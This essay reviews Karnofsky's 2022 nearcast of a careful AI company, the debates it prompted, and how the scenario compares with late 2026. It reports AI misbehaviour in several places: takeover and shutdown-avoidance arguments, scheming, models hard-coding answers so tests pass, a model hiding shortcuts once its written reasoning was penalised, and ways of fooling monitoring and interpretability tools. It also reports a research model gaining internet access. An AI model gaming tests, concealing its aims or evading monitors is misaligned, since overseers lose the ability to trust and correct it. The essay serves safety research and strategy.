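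He suspected that some people preferred to wait for a miracle because they disliked public relations and would rather do research. They might still be right about the odds. Karnofsky himself expected society's response to look like a "dumpster fire", and according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), he later thought humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible. He had joined Anthropic by then, and he still thought an AI company could reduce the risk by developing cheap safety measures that others might copy.

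### The disagreement with Soares

The objection about ambitious aims came up in a long exchange between Karnofsky and Soares in late 2022. Karnofsky (2023) summarised the exchange in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, and Soares reviewed the text. They agreed that a powerful AI is dangerous if it seeks things useful for almost any goal, such as resources or protection from being switched off, and does not reliably avoid obviously unacceptable actions. They also agreed that developers would probably create such an AI if they pushed it towards ever more impressive results and judged it mainly by those results.

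Karnofsky therefore proposed a training process that he thought unusually safe. Developers would build a model about a thousand times larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and train it to predict text. They would then use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular alignment researcher, called Alice in the discussion. Karnofsky would think humanity could realistically hope to get lucky if this process had at least a 20% chance of producing safe and powerful AI, but that it needed a major advance if the chance were 10% or less.

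Soares expected the process to fail. At first the model can predict Alice from superficial habits, such as examining one part of a neural network after another. Once she reaches the limits of existing knowledge, those habits no longer predict what she does. The model then has to learn how people step back, reconsider what they want, remove obstacles and improve their position. Human writing is full of examples of these skills, which apply to almost any goal.

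The model learns much less from the same writing about why Alice behaves decently. She wouldn't murder a stranger for money, but neither would someone in her position who secretly wanted to fill the world with paperclips, because murder would be a poor way to achieve that goal. The model can therefore predict her behaviour without learning her values. When it later does original research, it may reconsider its own goals and reach conclusions that Alice never would.

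Soares was about 85% confident in this argument. Karnofsky could imagine reaching about 70% if he thought about it in much more detail, but he didn't trust that Soares had thought it through as well as Soares believed. Their most important disagreement was over whether valuable alignment research requires that kind of reflection and ambition. Soares thought it did, but Karnofsky could imagine an AI that was foolish in many ways and rarely questioned its aims but still did excellent research. They also disagreed about how much training an AI would need to reliably avoid obviously dangerous actions. Karnofsky thought this mattered less, because an AI that reflects less is less likely to end up in situations where its training no longer applies.

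Karnofsky and Soares discussed what might change their minds. Karnofsky thought Soares should reconsider if AI trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became the main contributor to a serious alignment paper while showing little sign of reflection. Karnofsky would reconsider his own view if AI often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced no comparable alignment research. Soares was less optimistic about getting a clear result, since he considered much existing alignment work hopeless and might not accept an AI's version of it as progress.

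A commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* gave Soares's argument much less weight than Soares did, but still thought Karnofsky's training process was "pretty doomed". The commenter thought Soares overestimated how much research depends on noticing that one's ideas are wrong and abandoning them. On this view, the main obstacle for researchers is finding good ideas among a huge number of possibilities. If so, an AI might do a lot of useful research without reflecting much on its goals.

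A later reviewer thought neither side had a decisive case but was more worried than Karnofsky. The reviewer noted that their own work on alignment had led them to reflect a lot about values, and that even a perfect copy of a human might abuse unlimited power. The reviewer also wondered why Karnofsky expected a small amount of reinforcement learning to be enough, given the later success of OpenAI's o1 and o3 models. That success is also a problem for his March 2023 argument, which counted the small role of reinforcement learning in the leading models as a favourable sign, while guessing that it would grow.

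### Is luck a reasonable default?

Karnofsky thought that "luck could be enough" should be the strong default because takeover is a fairly specific event, so anyone who considers it almost certain has to explain why. One reader agreed about the burden of proof but doubted that the default was strong. The reader argued that the people who introduced social media and industrial food showed little foresight about the long-term harm, and that humanity has never had much control over where technology leads. In the reader's view, a good outcome requires unusually successful coordination, not just the absence of a catastrophe.

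The reader has a point, since a future in which people build ever more capable AI and remain in control of all of it also sounds specific. We can't tell which outcome is more likely from how they are described. Karnofsky's default is a good reason to demand strong arguments for a 99% risk of takeover, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 20% and 80%.

Another reader thought alignment might generalise further than capabilities, the reverse of Yudkowsky's claim, because people write so much about human values that they are easier to learn than advanced abilities. Someone else replied that knowing what people value is different from caring about it. They added that a model trained on human writing also learns about ambition and rivalry, and that autocrats seldom use unchecked power well.

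### The 2025 book and the case for a halt

In their 2025 book for the public, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) with methods like today's would kill everyone. They want governments to agree to stop its development worldwide. Harlan (2024) had already announced in *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI had made public communication and policy change its top priority because it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time. Karnofsky thought pessimists undervalued this kind of public work.

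In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argued that restraint by the leading developers would only delay disaster unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere, a view that fits a worldwide halt. Karnofsky's IAIA would also try to stop dangerous projects, but would let developers continue if their systems met its standards. This approach makes sense if tests on today's systems provide useful evidence about tomorrow's. Yudkowsky believes they don't, in which case a company could pass every test and still build something that kills everyone.

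*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* replied that humans may not have to align superintelligence themselves. They could align AI of roughly human ability and give it the harder job. Ten thousand digital copies of the best and most trustworthy researchers, working at ten times human speed, would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. But this assumes that the copies are both trustworthy and useful, which Soares doubts.

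It also assumes that AI stays near human level long enough to do the work. *The Problem*, a statement of the pessimists' case, claims that AI vastly outperforms people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One reader objected that this had not happened in chess, Go, essay writing, programming or mathematics. Chess programs took decades to progress from playing a legal game to beating the world champion. AI has since become far better at mathematics and programming, but the reader was right that there is usually an intermediate period. But Karnofsky thought this period might last only months for AI research.

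### Does trained behaviour generalise as intended?

Experiments can now test part of the disagreement about generalisation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour to about zero on one test of fictional dilemmas, which is the sort of generalisation Karnofsky hoped for. Training on stories about well-behaved AI also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

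Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on it but not on separate audits. The companies in Karnofsky's failure story have a similar problem when they train away only the misbehaviour they can see. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

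The two accounts, both from Anthropic, are compatible. Some training methods can generalise well even if alignment training often does not, but developers can't assume from a good test score that they have found one. This favours Karnofsky's uncertainty over confidence in either direction, although it suggests that success depends more on careful work than on luck. Yudkowsky could reply that he never expected these models to reveal the most serious problems, because none of the tests gave a model much more capable than its supervisors a real chance to take control. But that would weaken the discouraging results as evidence for his view as well as the encouraging results as evidence against it. Good behaviour that is limited to narrow contexts doesn't show that a model would seek power.

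## Who has used the method since, and how has the 2022 scenario held up?

Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann took up the nearcast soon after Karnofsky published it, and he commented on their draft. Karnofsky had given only a wide range for the odds of AI takeover. Lifland gave Magma a 25% chance of avoiding a catastrophe caused by AI, and Siegmann gave it 56%. Lifland expected his estimate to end up somewhere between 10% and 50% if he spent a few months thinking about it full-time, and Siegmann expected hers to end up between 42% and 78%.

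They meant somewhat different things by success. Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need an AI so well aligned that people could safely hand it full control of the future. He gave a 10% chance to some unforeseen theoretical insight, and 5% each to a general theory of how agents work, a makeshift method that happens to hold up, and interpretability tools that could find a model's idea of human values and make the model pursue those values.

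Siegmann assumed, for simplicity, that it would be enough for an AI to do what its operators intend. She put the chance of getting such an AI without special effort at 10% to 60%. Otherwise, she thought Magma had a 50% chance of having useful AI assistants. She estimated that it would succeed 50% to 90% of the time with them and 10% of the time without them. Using the midpoint of each range, the overall chance of success is 0.35 + 0.65 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1), or 61%, close to her figure.

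Lifland and Siegmann also wanted to know how much doubling the effort would help. As a rough guide, they estimated the effect of losing half the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, which they found easier to imagine. Lifland thought this would reduce Magma's chance of success by about 3%, from 25% to 24.25%, and Siegmann thought it would reduce it by about 0.4%, from 56% to about 55.8%. Lifland's explanation was that success depends mostly on how hard alignment turns out to be, which nobody controls. But the field was small in 2022, so halving it may be a poor guide to what a leading company could achieve by moving much of its own staff to safety.

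They were more doubtful than Karnofsky about having AI systems debate in front of a human judge. The original theoretical argument for debate assumes a judge who reasons perfectly. Researchers who tried it found that a dishonest debater can often hide a fatal error where it is very hard to find. Juries usually reach the right verdict, but the people who appear before them may distort the facts less than an AI whose only goal is to win.

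Lifland also doubted that Magma could break advanced work into steps simple enough for people to check. He thought a million chess players rated 1500 could not be combined to beat one player rated 2800. This is a better argument against replacing expert judgement than against checking it, since people can often recognise a good answer that they couldn't have found.

### A deal to deploy the most aligned AI

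Lifland and Siegmann proposed that AI companies agree to deploy whichever AI turned out to be most aligned, no matter who built it. They argued that luck plays a large part in alignment, so the company that spends the most on safety may not end up with the safest system.

In their example, one firm has a 10% chance of building an aligned AI and another has a 4% chance. Before any testing, the first firm should prefer its own AI. Suppose, for illustration, that it has a test which is right 90% of the time, whether or not the AI is aligned. The chance that the AI is aligned but fails by mistake is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance that it is misaligned and fails correctly is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the total chance of failure is 0.82. If the AI fails, the chance that it is aligned drops to 0.01/0.82, or about 1.2%. That is below the rival's 4%, so the firm should prefer the rival's AI.

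The deal doesn't help much in this example. If the firms deploy the first AI when it passes the test and the second when the first fails, their chance of success rises from 10% to 0.09 + 0.82 × 0.04, or about 12%. Even this assumes the two firms' chances are independent. If the first AI failed because alignment is hard, as Lifland's view suggests, the second probably has less than a 4% chance. The test would do more good if it led both firms to wait, which Lifland and Siegmann also wanted Magma to consider.

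### Using the nearcast to choose research

Buck Shlegeris (2023) used the nearcast to decide what research to do. In his talk *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it*, which drew heavily on Karnofsky's analysis of the deployment problem, he asked how technical work done now could improve the plan of a company in Magma's position.

He assumed that a company does end up in that position, that it handles alignment as sensibly as it can, that its plan resembles the one he had described, and that technical research is the best way for him to contribute. He was uneasy about the second assumption, because if companies are going to be careless, he might do more good by persuading them to be careful than by inventing techniques they will ignore.

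Shlegeris then sorted research projects by why they might be expected to help. Some produce a technique that a company would use immediately if it had to align a powerful AI today. Others aim for techniques that would work whatever future models are like. A third group produces the feared behaviour in a laboratory, so that researchers can test solutions on something close to the real problem.

He guessed that his research in the previous year was "maybe" twice as good as it would have been if he had hardly thought about the scenario. But he also thought he might have done about as well by deciding it would be nice to know what happens inside neural networks and then doing good science.

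When Shlegeris published the talk in June 2023, he regretted having sounded "way too blasé". He put the chance of AI takeover at 10-20% if companies followed a plan like his and deployed transformative AI within ten years. That had seemed low to him because his estimate used to be much higher and he often argued with more pessimistic people. He now called the risk unacceptable and said the plan made sense only for developers already in dire circumstances. He thought it plausible that people should aim for a 1% risk instead, partly by spreading the automation of research over a decade rather than a year.

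A nearcast could encourage this mistake. It starts with a company that already faces a terrible choice, so a plan can look good merely because the alternatives are worse. Shlegeris had thought keeping companies out of that situation was someone else's job.

### Karnofsky and if-then commitments

Karnofsky later worked on the standards that IAIA would have enforced. In 2023 he helped develop responsible scaling policies with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A company with such a policy makes if-then commitments to take certain precautions if its AI can do certain things. For example, if a model could help an ordinary person make a biological weapon, the company would make it hard to trick the model into helping. If a model could do AI research by itself, the company would have to make a strong public case that it had contained the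 risk of misalignment, or hope to pause.

Many companies adopted policies of this kind. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes what they share, including tests for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development and deployment if a company's precautions are insufficient.

In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said people had misunderstood those conditions. He and METR never meant companies to promise to stop regardless of what their competitors did. METR's original proposal let a company continue if its rivals were going ahead with equally capable and equally unprotected models, provided it was open about this. The policies were supposed to push companies to improve their precautions and to give regulators something to copy.

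Karnofsky thought the policies had partly succeeded. Anthropic's security team got more staff after pointing out that it couldn't meet the new policy without them, and much of the regulation under discussion borrowed from the policies. But some companies had made commitments they wouldn't keep, and critics treated every revision as a betrayal. He wanted future policies to drop unilateral pauses and keep targets that were ambitious but achievable.

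By then he worked at Anthropic, and through his wife he had a large financial stake in the company. His argument for staying in the race also favours his employer, which affects how much weight to give his judgement. He argued that many developers don't believe in the risks or don't care about them. If everyone who shared his concerns left the industry, he expected progress to slow only slightly, with the least careful people in charge.

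This is the inaction risk from his scenario, but here he was describing real companies. He also said more than he had in 2022 about when a company should stop. He said he would personally stop if an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If its aims were uncertain, his decision would depend on whether a pause would lead to regulation and restraint elsewhere or just to ridicule. He acknowledged that this was a difficult political judgement, and it leaves a company a lot of room to decide that stopping would be pointless.

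### Later plans for short timelines

Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *What's the short timeline plan?*, cited Karnofsky's nearcast. He found its list of measures insufficient for the stakes, though he noted that Karnofsky hadn't intended it as a complete plan. Hobbhahn thought AI might be able to replace a top researcher at an AI company by 2027. He imagined a company that would follow his advice but accept no more than a three-month delay, half the minimum time that Magma had.

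He also assumed no major breakthroughs in alignment or major changes in governance. He therefore set two minimum requirements. Companies must keep their model weights secure, and the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research must not be successfully scheming (hiding its real aims while working towards them).

Much of Hobbhahn's plan relies on the fact that models now often write out their reasoning before they answer. This hardly featured in Karnofsky's plan. Hobbhahn wanted companies to monitor the reasoning closely, and he thought they should accept up to twice the cost in ordinary uses and up to five times the cost in dangerous ones to keep it understandable.

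A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that the post assumed governments would not react in time, so it left out work that might make them more likely to intervene, or to intervene well. Someone who rejected that assumption might write a very different plan for the same timeline, perhaps with the US government supervising AI development and curbing the race.

*Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (Clymer, 2025) also sets out a plan for a responsible company called Magma. The plan resembles a nearcast, but Clymer presented it as his own playbook. He advised Magma to develop more powerful AI about as fast as it could until AI made its software research roughly three times faster, a threshold he called fairly arbitrary. Until then, Magma would spend most of its safety budget on preparation.

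He reasoned that most safety work will happen late, when AI can help with it. If AI makes researchers ten times as productive for eight months, they will do more than six years' work. Afterwards the company might hand research over to trustworthy AI, join a coordinated pause, or give up its lead as a warning to others. The plan depends on the company noticing the threshold in time and being willing to slow down after a long period of moving fast.

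*AI 2027*, the best-known scenario of 2025, describes what Lifland, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and their co-authors thought the future of AI would look like. A nearcast instead assumes that transformative AI will arrive soon in order to decide what to do about it, whether or not that is the most likely future.

In July 2026 the same team released *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls a wish list and a positive vision. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise Rodriguez's interview with Kokotajlo, in which they discussed how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development. Plan A is closer to Karnofsky's work because it recommends actions, but it focuses on reaching a future the team wants, whereas Karnofsky was trying to help a company with little time left.

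Others have questioned how much attention short timelines deserve. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of transformative AI arriving early from how much good people could do if it did. A related argument is that strategists should concentrate on the early part of the transition and leave later questions until AI has made strategists a hundred times more productive. That would favour Karnofsky's advice about phase 1 over his advice about phase 3. One reader replied that if such help has only a 50% chance of arriving in time, working on a later question now still has about half the value it otherwise would. That discount is too small to rule out working on an especially important question.

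### The scenario compared with late 2026

In *Framing AI strategy* (2023), Stein-Perlman listed nearcasting among ten approaches to AI strategy. He added the useful step of asking how the real world will differ from the assumed one and how this affects people's goals and options. Four years after Karnofsky wrote his scenario, some of those differences are visible.

Karnofsky assumed that Magma could hold back for 6 to 24 months because it had a large lead or its rivals were careful. In late 2026, no company has an obvious lead that large, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the frontier. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a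 central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Karnofsky would presumably approve, but a company that can stop for eleven days after an incident may still be unable to wait six months.

Karnofsky's assumption about training has held up fairly well. Companies still train models on large amounts of human data and then reward good performance, though they now make heavy use of tasks such as programming, where a computer can check the result. Automatic scores, which were also part of Cotra's story, avoid some of the mistakes of human judges but can still reward what merely looks right. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky described models that write the expected answers into a program so that it passes its tests without doing the job. He saw an advantage in this because researchers can try to stop such behaviour and measure whether it becomes less common,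 although they may only be teaching the model to hide it.

Models are also less opaque than Karnofsky assumed, but researchers are far from understanding them fully. Lindsey wrote in a December 2026 update that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools as a basis for monitoring models in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence. This is roughly the partial success that he gave an even chance.

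The scenario differs most from reality in how suddenly AI becomes important. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) tracks the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

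Magma's single large decision has therefore become a series of smaller ones about systems that are already useful for AI research. Karnofsky and Cotra both expected something like this but left it out for simplicity. Making a series of decisions gives companies more chances to learn from mistakes, but at this pace they have only months to apply the lessons before the next system arrives. The economy is still growing far more slowly than 30% a year, so that part of the scenario remains accurate.

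IAIA still does not exist. METR and others do some of its monitoring, but no international body both does this work and has the influence to get dangerous projects shut down. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, the kind of change Karnofsky had recommended the year before. Critics who organised a public statement calling Anthropic unsafe cited this decision against the company, according to The Next Web (November 2026) in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

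Karnofsky reasoned that a company achieves little by pausing alone. If he is right, restraint depends even more on an outside body that can make every company stop. Members of the AI Futures Project, including Lifland, published tentative proposals for US regulation in August 2026, but Karnofsky had found the regulatory environment "very disappointing" a year earlier.

### A test of one of his warnings

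In 2022, Karnofsky advised Magma not to train its AI against the tools it uses to look for deception. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes an accident that tested a similar idea. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone relying on its reasoning to spot them. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gave this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

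This supports Karnofsky's advice, but his warning was mainly about tools that examine a model's internal workings, not its written reasoning. Training can easily change what a model writes without making a similar change to how it decides what to do, so we can't infer from Google's accident how easily a model could learn to fool those tools.

Lifland and Siegmann's response had suggested a compromise: Magma could train its AI with one interpretability tool and keep a second, as different as possible, only for checking the result. If training had merely taught the AI to fool the first tool, the second might still detect the problem. But Magma would have to resist training against the second tool whenever it found something wrong.
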